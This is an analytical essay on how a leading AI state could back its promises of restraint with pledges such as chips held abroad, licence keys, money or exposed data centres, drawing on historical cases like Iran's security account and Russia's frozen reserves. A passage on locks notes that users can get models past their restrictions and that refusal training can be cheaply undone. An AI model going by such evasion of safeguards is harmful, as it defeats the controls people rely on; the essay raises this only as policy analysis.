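Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, looked for average effects in records of military disputes since 1946. RAND, which published the study, says the evidence of deterrence is clearest for heavy ground forces stationed near a potential enemy but not on its border. Light ground forces inside the ally's territory were associated with more disputes, according to The National Interest's *A New Study Says If You Want to Prevent a War Send Tanks*. This could be partly because governments send troops where they expect trouble, although the researchers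 tried to correct for that. Troops seem to deter mainly because they can fight, and much less because their deaths would commit their government.

Reiter (2025), in *Untied Hands*, argues that the United States never meant its small garrisons as tripwires, even in Berlin. In his account, governments avoid binding themselves so that they stay free to keep out of a war, and they write alliance treaties to preserve that freedom. A leading AI state may be just as reluctant to bind itself, but a promise of restraint would not risk dragging it into a war, which is what the governments Reiter describes feared.

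Even a perfect tripwire would secure only a positive assurance, the promise to defend an ally. It would not stop the defender from attacking the ally, and the defender's troops would already be inside the country. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union signed mutual assistance pacts with Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. It promised to respect their sovereignty, and they agreed to let it station tens of thousands of troops on their soil. In June 1940, with those troops in place, the Soviet Union occupied all three countries.

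### Iran's security account

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze Iran's assets ten days later. The Algiers Accords of January 1981 freed the last 52 American captives and most of the frozen assets. They also created a tribunal in The Hague to settle the two sides' financial claims. American companies had to drop their lawsuits against Iran in American courts, so they needed assurance that Iran would pay if it lost at the tribunal.

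Part of the frozen Iranian money became security for awards against Iran. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes how this worked. In August 1981 the United States sent $2.04 billion of Iranian deposits to a Dutch bank, which put $1 billion into a security account and passed the rest to Iran. Algeria's central bank acted as escrow agent. The account could be used only to secure and pay awards against Iran. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up promptly. This duty lasted until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award, after which Iran would get back whatever was left.

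The account therefore began as money that happened to be within American reach, and the Accords turned it into a true pledge with an agreed purpose and trigger and a neutral holder. It also avoided two of the usual problems with pledges: nobody had to decide whether to punish Iran, because the bank paid each award out of the account, and the money compensated the people Iran owed.

Only Iran posted security for the tribunal's awards. It later complained to the tribunal that the United States had posted none for awards in Iran's favour, and it argued that no other state in international litigation had ever had to give such a guarantee.

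For about a decade the arrangement worked as designed. Payments often took the balance below $500 million, and Iran restored it with interest the account had earned, which the tribunal allowed. In a separate 1990 settlement, Iran paid a lump sum for the smallest American claims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* records that 1,066 claimants received all of their principal and about 35% of their interest.

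In November 1992 several large awards reduced the balance to about $254 million, and this time Iran did not restore it. Iran said the money left was enough to cover the remaining claims, and that war with Iraq and lower oil prices had made payment harder. In December 2000 the tribunal ruled that the text plainly required $500 million, whatever the remaining claims were worth. It found Iran in breach but declined to order payment, because it expected Iran to comply.

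Iran still didn't pay. In the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the judges formally asked Iran to pay and added that they had done all they could. They refused two measures the United States had suggested to put pressure on Iran. One would have let the United States pay any awards it owed Iran into the account until the account was full, and the other would have suspended Iran's own claims until it complied.

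By 2004 Iran said it had paid every award to American nationals, and these came to more than $2 billion over the life of the tribunal. So the account served its purpose, even though Iran broke the rule about refilling it. The money already in the account was secure, but nothing backed Iran's promise to add more.

This complicates the idea that a leading AI state should add to its pledge as it grows richer. The later payments would come due when the leader was stronger and had less reason to care about the holder's complaints. It would be safer to collect more at the start, or to make each new deposit a condition for something the leader still wants.

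The American record is less clear. Mondaq, a legal news service, reported in February 2026 that several Iranian claims were still pending, most of them over military equipment that the Shah had bought before the 1979 revolution. In 2020 the tribunal ordered the United States to pay about $29 million and return some property, including a Stradivarius violin, and it was unclear how far the United States had complied. American claimants could collect from an account, whereas Iran had to rely on the American government to pay. This is the pattern one would expect if the account helped secure payment, but the two sides' claims were too different to prove that it did.

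### Russia's reserves

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its central bank had about $640 billion in reserves. Within days the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of it. Most of this was in Europe, mainly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Russia had invaded despite the risk of losing the money, and it continued the war after the freeze.

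Russia had not given these reserves to anyone as security, so this case does not show that money cannot restrain a determined government. Russia held them abroad because central banks keep reserves in foreign currencies, usually in the countries that issue them. In 1994 it had promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but it pledged nothing as security for that promise.

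Russia therefore had no warning in any agreement that it would lose the money if it invaded. A month after the invasion, its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody predicting Western sanctions could have imagined the freeze. He had reasons to sound aggrieved, but if he was being honest, Russia had thought it very unlikely that it would lose the money. If Russia had expected a one-in-five chance of a freeze and thought it would eventually get half the money back, its expected loss would have been $30 billion, a tenth of the amount exposed.

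Russia was also free to move its reserves. After earlier rounds of sanctions, it sold most of its American government bonds and bought more gold and Chinese currency. An owner planning a breach can reduce this kind of exposure beforehand, which escrow is designed to prevent.

For these reasons the invasion is weak evidence against pledges. It doesn't show what Russia would have done if it had placed $300 billion with a neutral holder in 1994 and agreed to forfeit the money if it crossed the border. Outsiders are also less likely to notice when deterrence works, because a war that a government decided not to start for fear of losing its reserves wouldn't make the news.

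True pledges are easier to study, but the evidence from them is also biased. A government that plans to break its promise has less reason to hand over something valuable, so agreements with pledges may last partly because the governments that sign them are more honest. The medieval records are biased in the opposite direction, because rulers demanded hostages from the people they trusted least.

The Russian case is better evidence about how holders behave. Freezing the reserves was quick because it cost the holders little and they could undo it. Confiscating them was much harder, for several reasons:

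- International law generally protects a foreign central bank's property. It lets states take countermeasures against a wrongdoer, but these are supposed to be reversible so that the wrongdoer has a reason to stop.
- European officials feared that other central banks would move their reserves out of the euro.
- Belgium feared that it would have to repay the money if Russia won in court, and that Russia would seize Western assets in return.
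- Frozen money could be traded for concessions in a peace deal, which would be impossible once Ukraine had spent it.

The last of these is the old problem that a holder who kills the hostage loses all influence. The holders first responded by using what the pledge earned and leaving the pledge alone. In June 2024 the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion, to be repaid from the profits on the frozen assets.

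In 2025 the European Commission proposed going further by lending Ukraine the cash from frozen Russian assets that had built up at Euroclear. Belgium refused unless the other members shared the risk without limit. That December EU leaders dropped the plan for the time being and borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets, reserving the right to use the assets to repay the loan. Almost four years after the invasion, the holders had neither returned the money nor confiscated it.

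An American draft peace plan, leaked in November 2025, would have put $100 billion of the frozen assets into rebuilding Ukraine under American leadership and given the United States half of the profits. Williamson warned about this temptation to profit from a pledge when he doubted that money was the ideal one.

The states holding Russia's assets had combined economies more than twenty times the size of Russia's, and they still hesitated to confiscate those assets. A small state or a neutral bank would have far more to fear from confiscating the assets of a much stronger AI power.

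### Sanctions that return unless someone stops them

If holders are likely to hesitate, an agreement can make the penalty take effect unless they act to prevent it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did this with a mechanism known as snapback. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, and in return the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new resolution to do so.

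The solution was to have the Council vote on keeping the sanctions lifted instead of on restoring them. A participant in the agreement could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. If the Council didn't pass a resolution within thirty days to keep the sanctions lifted, the old sanctions returned. Russia and China couldn't prevent this with a veto, because a veto would only block that resolution. The power to trigger snapback expired in October 2025.

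The European Union used the same idea in December 2025. Until then, its members had to renew the freeze on Russia's reserves every six months, and a single government could have ended it by voting no. The new rule keeps the reserves frozen until the members decide otherwise.

Iran stood to lose the UN's sanctions relief, which nobody can value precisely. That relief covered arms, missile technology and the assets of named companies and officials. Iran's oil sales and access to foreign banks were worth much more, but they depended mainly on relief from American and European sanctions.

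At first Iran kept to the main limits. In May 2018 the United States left the agreement under a new president and brought back its own sanctions. A year later Iran began to exceed the limits in stages. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, but almost every other member of the Council said the United States had lost that right by leaving.

France, Britain and Germany did not use the power until 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it expired. By then Iran had been enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, for years, and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June. The three governments offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. In September Iran and the UN's nuclear inspectors agreed on a framework for the inspectors' return, but the Europeans thought it was not enough.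 The Council did not pass a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, so they returned at the end of the month.

Legally, snapback worked as designed, but it had little effect on what Iran did. The threat may have helped produce the framework for inspections, but Iran said the framework no longer applied once the sanctions were back. Although the penalty was automatic, it depended on governments to enforce it, and Russia and China called the sanctions invalid and refused.

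The penalty was also all or nothing, so the Europeans had reason to hold it back while Iran's breaches grew. Once the United States had cut off most of Iran's oil income, the UN sanctions were a much smaller additional threat. In the terms of the earlier models, American policy had already used up most of *K*.

*The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, an analysis by the American law firm Gibson Dunn, lists snapback sanctions among the pressures that left Iran economically strained and isolated before the United States and Israel went to war with it. That suggests the sanctions weakened Iran, but a penalty can weaken a government without making it keep its promise.

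The agreement had a larger gap on the American side. Any of the other participants could trigger snapback against Iran, but nothing comparable would happen to the United States if it left. Iran's only remedy was to stop keeping its own promises. The American change of course in 2018 was a simple case of the type shift that Patell and Guest describe, in which a later government has different aims. The agreement contained no pledge that might have restrained that government. In both the Algiers Accords and the nuclear agreement, only the weaker state gave security for its promises.

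Money was central again when the United States and Iran returned to talks in June 2026. Stratfor's *U.S., Iran* (2026) reports an Iranian news agency's claim that Iran would receive $12 billion of its frozen funds through intermediary accounts, in two instalments of $6 billion. If so, the United States was protecting itself by releasing the money in stages, while Iran still held nothing that belonged to the United States.

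### Whole populations as hostages

In the largest modern pledge, the United States and the Soviet Union held each other's people hostage, in the sense that Schelling described, without either side handing anyone over. Each government therefore had almost everything it valued at stake.

This kind of pledge can work even when retaliation is unlikely. If a government values its cities a thousand times more than anything it could gain by attacking, then by the earlier condition, *pK* > *G*, even a 0.2% chance of retaliation should deter it. Someone holding one prince or one bank account needs a far more believable threat, because the government has less to lose.

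The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other in a full-scale war. Mazarr attributes the nuclear peace to guaranteed retaliation, although he notes that both sides also explored weapons that might have let them strike first and avoid retaliation. Patell and Guest point out that the United States at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. Leaders evidently considered the danger in their decisions.

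It is harder to say how much war the danger prevented. Reiter argues that the risk of nuclear war was much lower than people think, even in the Berlin and Cuban crises, because neither side wanted to fight. Gleditsch, a political scientist who reviewed Reiter's book, says it finds essentially no case of a crisis escalating by accident. But governments may have wanted to avoid war largely because their cities were exposed, so their caution fits Schelling's view as well as Reiter's.

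Mutual vulnerability did not prevent smaller conflicts. The superpowers armed opposing sides in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. A state is unlikely to destroy its hostages over a minor offence, just as the Zhou court did not kill the duke of Zheng's heir when the duke's soldiers stole its grain.

For most of the Cold War, these populations were simply within reach of the other side's missiles. In 1972, though, the two governments came close to formally pledging them when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which each in effect promised to leave most of its own people undefended. The treaty allowed each country only two sites for defence against long-range missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each, and a later change cut this to one site.

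The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is one of the few modern cases in which a state that gave a pledge became much stronger than the state holding it while the pledge was in force. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had a far larger economy and far better technology than Russia. In December 2001 it gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, saying it needed defences against smaller states such as North Korea, and in June 2002 it left. Russia objected but could not prevent the withdrawal.

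Americans remained hostages even after the United States, the stronger side, left the treaty. It then deployed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, but Russia kept well over a thousand nuclear warheads ready to launch. Russia's security had never depended on the treaty's legal promise alone, because Russia could still kill the hostages with its own weapons.

A forgoing state would want the same kind of protection, with a pledge that stayed exposed even if the leader abandoned the agreement. But nuclear vulnerability protects only states that can retaliate or have an ally willing to retaliate for them. Nearly all the others have promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire the weapons that would let them hold a stronger state's cities hostage.

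## What a leading AI state could pledge

A leading AI state could pledge money, or chips and company shares that it owns or buys, and it could let outsiders switch off some of its systems. The main question is whether any of these would still restrain it once it was far stronger than the state it had made its promise to.

Five questions help to decide what a leading AI state could pledge. How much would the leader mind losing the pledge? Can the holder carry out the forfeiture? Could the leader take the pledge back or replace it? Would the holder want to keep it even if the leader behaved well? Will the leader still mind losing it after several more years of progress in AI? Most existing proposals concern the United States and its rivals, chiefly China, so they need some adapting for a small state that forgoes frontier AI.

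### Access to AI services

The easiest thing for the leader to offer is access to its AI. This could be very valuable to a state that forgoes building its own, because its companies and hospitals could use better systems than it could have built. But offering access gives the leader no reason to keep its promise. The systems run on the leader's computers, so it could break its promise and cut off the other state at the same moment without losing anything.

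In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could do this. On 2 June the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to let the government review advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no mandatory licensing, according to *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so it switched the models off for everybody, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

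Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export control law unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the government had not published the order. The models became available again on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article on what it called a de facto licensing system. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that by then OpenAI had said it would, under pressure from the administration, at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted.

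A single unpublished order made the models unavailable worldwide for nineteen days, though the government was not trying to coerce a forgoing state. The order also cut off American users, which probably gave Washington a reason to settle the matter. If Anthropic had been able to tell foreigners from Americans, the government could have kept foreigners out for much longer with little disruption at home.

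*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make access harder to withdraw. A tamper-proof case would hold each AI chip and a second processor that checks what the chip does and can enforce agreed rules. The leader could then load an encrypted model onto sealed chips inside the forgoing state. That state could run the model in private but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back.

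This would protect the forgoing state against a sudden cut-off. It still wouldn't be a pledge, because the leader would lose nothing by breaking its promise, and the model would soon be out of date.

### Chips in another country

Patell and Guest consider having the United States place assets in escrow and see three difficulties: when to return the assets, how much to deposit, and how to stop the United States from taking them back by force.

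If the leader gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait for that date and then attack. The holder could instead keep the deposit for some years after the leader reaches a given level of AI, which would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up. That might reassure China, but it would do less for a state that has promised not to catch up.

Patell and Guest's other answer would suit a leading AI state better. The leader would house a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and keep training and running models on them remotely. It would not need the chips back, so they could stay pledged for as long as the promise lasted. If the leader broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

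Using chips also makes it easier to deposit enough. A government that locks up $100 billion in cash loses the use of that money from the first day. Suppose instead that it places $100 billion of chips abroad, where they cost $5 billion a year more to run than at home. It pays only the extra $5 billion a year while it behaves, but it risks the whole amount if it doesn't. (These figures are illustrative.)

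As for theft, a data centre is much easier to disable than to capture. The host can cut the power in seconds, and a leader that bombed the site would destroy what it wanted to recover. The host can also start small, by shutting down one hall for a week over a minor breach. The leader's best escape is to prepare in advance by copying its models home, doing its most important work there, and treating the chips abroad as a loss it can bear.

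American companies already run AI data centres in other countries, and they share control of them with other parties. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that G42, an Emirati company, would build and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. At such a site, the host government controls the land and the power supply, the American companies control the software and the models, and the US government decides through export rules whether more chips can be sent. The host government could seize the chips, just as other governments could freeze Russia's reserves before 2022, but the chips don't secure an American promise unless an agreement says they are forfeited if the United States breaks it.

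The American think tank CNAS (2025) urged Washington to promote American AI infrastructure around the world while the United States still leads. Many chips may therefore go abroad anyway. But a government that builds abroad to gain influence will choose hosts it can influence, which makes them unsuitable to hold the chips in escrow.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that might meet this need. A third country or an international institution would run it, preferably in a state not strongly aligned with either side. Both sides would inspect the building and its hardware, and in normal operation nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. The centre would mainly be used to check whether a state was complying with an AI agreement without exposing that state's secrets. But states could also train and run AI there,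 and a state that did so could not leave the agreement and keep all its compute. Harack and colleagues suggest governments might move chips to neutral ground gradually and in step, so that each can reassure the other before risking more.

A forgoing state may have few chips to move, so it might instead close one laboratory for each batch the leader moved. That would be safer than closing them all at the start, as long as the state kept an important one open until the last batch arrived.

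A host can always seize a data centre by force, even one that foreign guards protect like an embassy, and it would gain very valuable hardware. Encryption could prevent it from getting the models as well. Harack and colleagues add that building several centres in different countries would stop any one host from extracting concessions by threatening a shutdown. They think that construction could start immediately, but that some security problems have no publicly known robust solution. The leading state would be making its best models easier for foreign spies to reach, and it might refuse for that reason alone.

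### How a fixed stock of chips loses its hold

A pledge of chips also has to keep up with progress in AI. Suppose the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls tenfold every year. Suppose also that when the leader signs, it would cost $100 billion to replace the capability its pledged chips provide, and the leader would gain $60 billion by breaking its promise. Replacing the same capability would cost $10 billion after one year and $1 billion after two. Within three months, the pledge would be worth less than the $60 billion the leader would gain by breaking its promise.

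This example probably overstates the problem. Better software also lets old chips do more, so after a year the pledged chips could be running better models than when they arrived. And a falling price for last year's capability is weak evidence about the value of the newest systems, which the leader would value most.

A better measure may be the share of the leader's compute that the holder could take away. Suppose the leader has 100 units at home and 50 abroad as the pledge, so it would lose a third of its compute if it breached the treaty. If its stock at home triples every year while the pledge stays at 50, the share at risk falls to 14% after one year and 5% after two. To keep the share at a third, the leader would have to add 100 units abroad in the first year and 300 in the second.

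Even a constant share may not be enough. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that algorithms would keep improving even if states capped compute. A leader might eventually be able to dominate a weaker state with the chips it had left.

Iran failed to refill its security account, which shows the danger of relying on later deposits. The parties could instead agree that the leader may turn on new chips at home only after matching chips are running abroad. Inspectors would then have to count the leader's chips, and the leader might resist that.

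### Licence keys

The leader could also keep its chips on its own territory and give other states a say in whether the chips run. Petrie and colleagues' sealed chips could require an electronic operating licence that expires unless the issuer renews it. The licence has to expire because a chip's owner could block an order to stop but could not forge a renewal.

Harack and colleagues point out that if the leader holds the keys used to issue these licences, it can leave the agreement and keep full use of its chips. The leader can get no new licences after leaving if the other side holds the keys. Several states could also share the power to sign licences.

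If ten states hold keys and every licence needs all ten signatures, one hostile or bribed holder can stop the leader's AI, and so can an attack on any place where a key is stored. If six signatures are enough, five states have to refuse before the AI stops. That protects the leader from a single rogue holder, but a leader planning a breach then has to win over only six of the ten.

Unlike a fixed stock of chips abroad, this pledge grows as the leader adds chips, provided every new chip needs a licence. The holders have nothing to steal, although they could demand favours each time a licence came up for renewal. To limit that power, Petrie and colleagues suggest baseline rules that would always allow some work, such as running models the parties had already approved as safe. A dispute would then stop the leader from developing new systems but would not close its hospitals. These rules also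 make the penalty smaller, however, and the leader might need only the approved models to bully a small neighbour.

The parties face a similar choice over how long each licence lasts. With three-month licences, a leader could break its promise just after a renewal and still use all its chips for three months. One-week licences would reduce that to a week, but a technical fault or a late signature could shut down much of the leader's economy.

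The leader could evade the pledge by making chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie note that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, so other states would have some time to react. Advanced AI could shorten that time. Chips already in use are another gap, because they have no locks. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

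Aarne and Petrie also calculate when two rival blocs would keep an agreement based on such chips. They assume that each bloc values winning the AI race at least 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, but not much more, and that breaking the agreement first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning. A perceived risk of catastrophe of about 10% could then be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement.

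A forgoing state could rely on this far less. If the leader were certain to win, assigned a value of zero to a catastrophe, and placed the same value on winning, it would keep the agreement only if it put the risk of catastrophe above one in three. With no serious competitor to race against, it might well put the risk lower.

### Penalties that need no decision

Key-holders may hesitate to act against a powerful state, as the holders of Russia's reserves did. Patell and Guest therefore consider penalties that take effect automatically. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to crucial military data centres when it detects an American first strike. The leader's own systems are the pledge, and the switch replaces the holder. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran was similar, but a government still had to start it.

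An automatic penalty needs a reliable trigger. Sensors may detect a missile attack, but not the series of small demands by which a strong state can gradually subordinate a weak one. An enemy could also fake evidence of an attack to disable the leader's defences. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would add up to a 26% chance of at least one over thirty years.

The parties could let somebody cancel a mistaken penalty, but a dominant state would pressure whoever had that power. They could also make the penalty temporary, which would limit the damage from a false alarm but also reduce the punishment for a real breach.

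The leader might also build new systems that the switch doesn't control. Patell and Guest suggest that building such systems could itself trigger the penalty, though they describe this as much more speculative. Enforcing this would require someone to find a secret project, which is harder than noticing a war. They also think the United States is very unlikely to agree today to give up so much sovereignty, and they are not sure it should.

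### Guarantees that remove the choice

A pledge leaves the leader free to break its promise but penalizes it for doing so. Other proposals aim to make a breach impossible. Sealed chips could block the training of models above a certain size, or block such models from running without agreed safeguards. The chips' owner could lock in such a rule for a fixed period, with no way to cancel it early. Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that fire only in response to an attack, and AI models that refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty.

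These locks are not pledges, because the leader forfeits nothing if it gets around them. A working lock would be better for a forgoing state than any pledge, since it would prevent harm that forfeiture can't undo.

Such locks would probably not work reliably. Users can often get AI models to do things that developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a copy of a model can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Other states would have to check the systems they knew about and be confident that the leader had no secret ones. A model that refuses to design weapons can still help with general research that the leader later uses to make them, or help build a successor without the restriction. Petrie and colleagues add that a developer might get around limits on model size by combining several smaller models into one system.

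Simpler locks look more promising. Patell and Guest point out that a weapon can detect its own location more easily than it can detect an attack on its owner. A weapon that won't work over a particular country should therefore be easier to build than one that can never strike first.

A partial lock could also reduce the pledge needed. If locks on the leader's weapons cut its gain from domination from 60 to 40, a pledge of 40 would be enough under the earlier condition, *V_D* ≤ *m\**.

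Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer guarantees that protect other states' sovereignty, because they could then keep most of their advantage. Lagging states may do better to demand limits on the lead while they still have some bargaining power, which for a state giving up its own programme means before the programme closes.

### Money, shares and historical objects

Money avoids most of the technical problems. The parties can count it, the holder can take a little at a time, and it compensates the victim. Its main weakness is that a country grown rich through AI would hardly miss it. If the United States deposited dollars or its own government bonds, it could also avoid the loss by issuing more dollars or refusing to honour the bonds. Gold, foreign currency or something else that the leader can't create would be safer.

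The leader could pledge shares in its AI companies, which should gain value as AI advances. If the holder had a claim to shares worth $400 billion and the shares rose tenfold in value, the pledge would be worth $4 trillion without anyone adding to it. But the companies, the share registers and the courts that settle disputes are mostly in the leader's country, so its legislature could cancel the holder's claim.

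The holder of shares might also profit from the breach they were meant to deter, because the shares could be worth most if the leader dominated everyone else. Losing the shares might not hurt the leader's government unless it had bought them itself or the shareholders who lost them had influence over it.

Patell and Guest tentatively suggest placing prized historical artefacts in escrow, because powerful AI could not produce more originals. The United States could, for example, deposit the signed copy of the Declaration of Independence with a small state, which could keep it in a vault. That state would have little reason to falsely claim a breach, since it could hardly use or sell the document.

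But a government about to gain lasting dominance would probably not hold back to save a document, and destroying the document would not help the victim. The holder would also have to guess how much a future government would care about the document, just as the enemy in Schelling's example had to guess whether the king loved his daughter.

### Data centres that rivals can attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that large AI projects are exposed to attack much as American and Soviet cities were during the Cold War. A state that feared a rival's bid for dominance could hack the rival's data centres, use insiders to corrupt its models or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the buildings. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

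Hendrycks and colleagues think the exposure would be hard to remove. They estimate that building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They add that hackers and insiders could still get in. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the defence of cities. Such an agreement would turn the existing exposure into something close to a deliberate pledge.

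The timing would still differ, because a holder normally acts after a breach, while a saboteur acts before the rival has finished its system. Acting early avoids having to punish a state that is already dominant, but it means attacking the leader for advancing, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. Forgoing states would have accepted the advance in return for a share of the benefits.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal for RAND, and Mazarr has since restated their main objections:

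- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.
- No obvious threshold would tell either side when to attack.
- A state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could prevent the attack.
- A constant threat to attack on uncertain evidence could itself start a war.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that poor intelligence could lead a state to miss a real breakthrough or to sabotage a project that was no threat. Rehman and colleagues also argued that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

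Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They do offer a threshold, the point at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave time to act. They also think a threshold can work without being exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test how destructive it would have to be. Even a determined state would have to divert money from research to protection.

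The reply is convincing about inexact thresholds but less so about speed. If the leader gets through the dangerous months unharmed, its rivals could lose their ability to sabotage it just as it becomes able to dominate them. Hendrycks and Khoja present the standoff as a way to gain some years until states can arrange something more stable, but a forgoing state needs security for much longer.

Mazarr would prefer the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making them more resilient. This could make war less likely, because neither side would gain much by striking first. But it would also leave rivals with less to threaten if the leader later broke a promise. Mazarr wants both governments to promise formally not to attack each other's AI progress,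 but neither would pledge anything that it would lose by breaking that promise.

### How the candidates compare

The table leaves out access to AI services and locks on the leader's systems, since neither is a pledge.

| Candidate | Worth to the leader | Can the holder forfeit it? | Can the leader retake or replace it? | Would the holder want to keep it? | Does its value last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
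| Chips abroad | High if they are a large share of its compute | Yes, by cutting the power | Hard to capture intact, easier to replace | Yes, the hardware is valuable | Only if the leader keeps adding chips |
| Licence keys | Very high | Yes, by refusing to sign | Yes, with chips that have no locks | No, but it could demand favours | Yes, if new chips need licences |
| Automatic penalties | Very high | Yes, if the trigger works | Yes, with systems outside the scheme | No | Only if new systems are included |
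| Money | Moderate | Yes | Easy to replace | Yes | No, if the leader grows much richer |
| Company shares | High for the owners | Only if the leader's law allows it | Yes, by changing the law | Yes | Yes, and it may grow |
| Historical objects | Low compared with domination | Yes, but with no gain to the victim | By force, but not replaceable | Hardly | Probably |
| Exposed data centres | Very high | Only if the holder can sabotage them | Yes, by hardening or dispersing them | No | Until the leader can defend them |

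Licence keys seem strongest in theory, because they put the most at risk and don't need replenishing. But they depend on technology that isn't ready and on a leading state willing to let foreigners stop its AI. Chips held abroad are a weaker pledge, but governments could start with a small number and use existing hardware.

### Who could hold the pledge

A forgoing state should not be the only holder of the pledge that protects it, because the leading state could conquer it and recover the pledge in the same attack. The commander's son could not live inside the walled town for the same reason.

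A small state acting alone could still keep gold in a vault or host a few thousand chips as security for a limited promise, such as supplying computing time or paying compensation. If the promise were larger, the small state might be afraid to declare the pledge forfeit, because the leader could respond with economic pressure that cost it far more than the pledge was worth.

A powerful third state would be harder to intimidate. China could resist American pressure better than most states, but the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and would be very unlikely to store its own there. China might also overlook a breach against a small state in return for a concession. The neutral hosts that Harack and colleagues have in mind would have less of a conflict of interest but would probably be weaker.

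Dividing the pledge among a group makes the leader less likely to escape without any loss. If a single holder has a 60% chance of acting after a breach, the leader has a 40% chance of losing nothing. If ten states each hold a tenth of the pledge and decide independently, each with the same 60% chance of acting, the leader's expected loss is still 60% of the pledge, but its chance of losing nothing falls to about one in 10,000. The advantage is much smaller if all ten fear the same threat.

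Licence keys suit a group particularly well because a state that holds one only has to stop signing after a breach, whereas a state that holds chips or money has to take action. To escape the penalty, the leader would have to either force enough governments to sign or capture their keys. Destroying the keys would not help, because the leader's chips would then get no more licences.

The group would be stronger if it included the states that supply the leader's chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands. These suppliers could refuse to replace chips that the group had shut down, which a small forgoing state could never do. Taiwan might be afraid to refuse, since it relies on the United States for its defence. But if the suppliers did refuse, a leader planning to break its promise would first need its own supply chain. New chip factories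 take years to build and are hard to hide, so other states would have some warning, unless AI made the factories much quicker to build.
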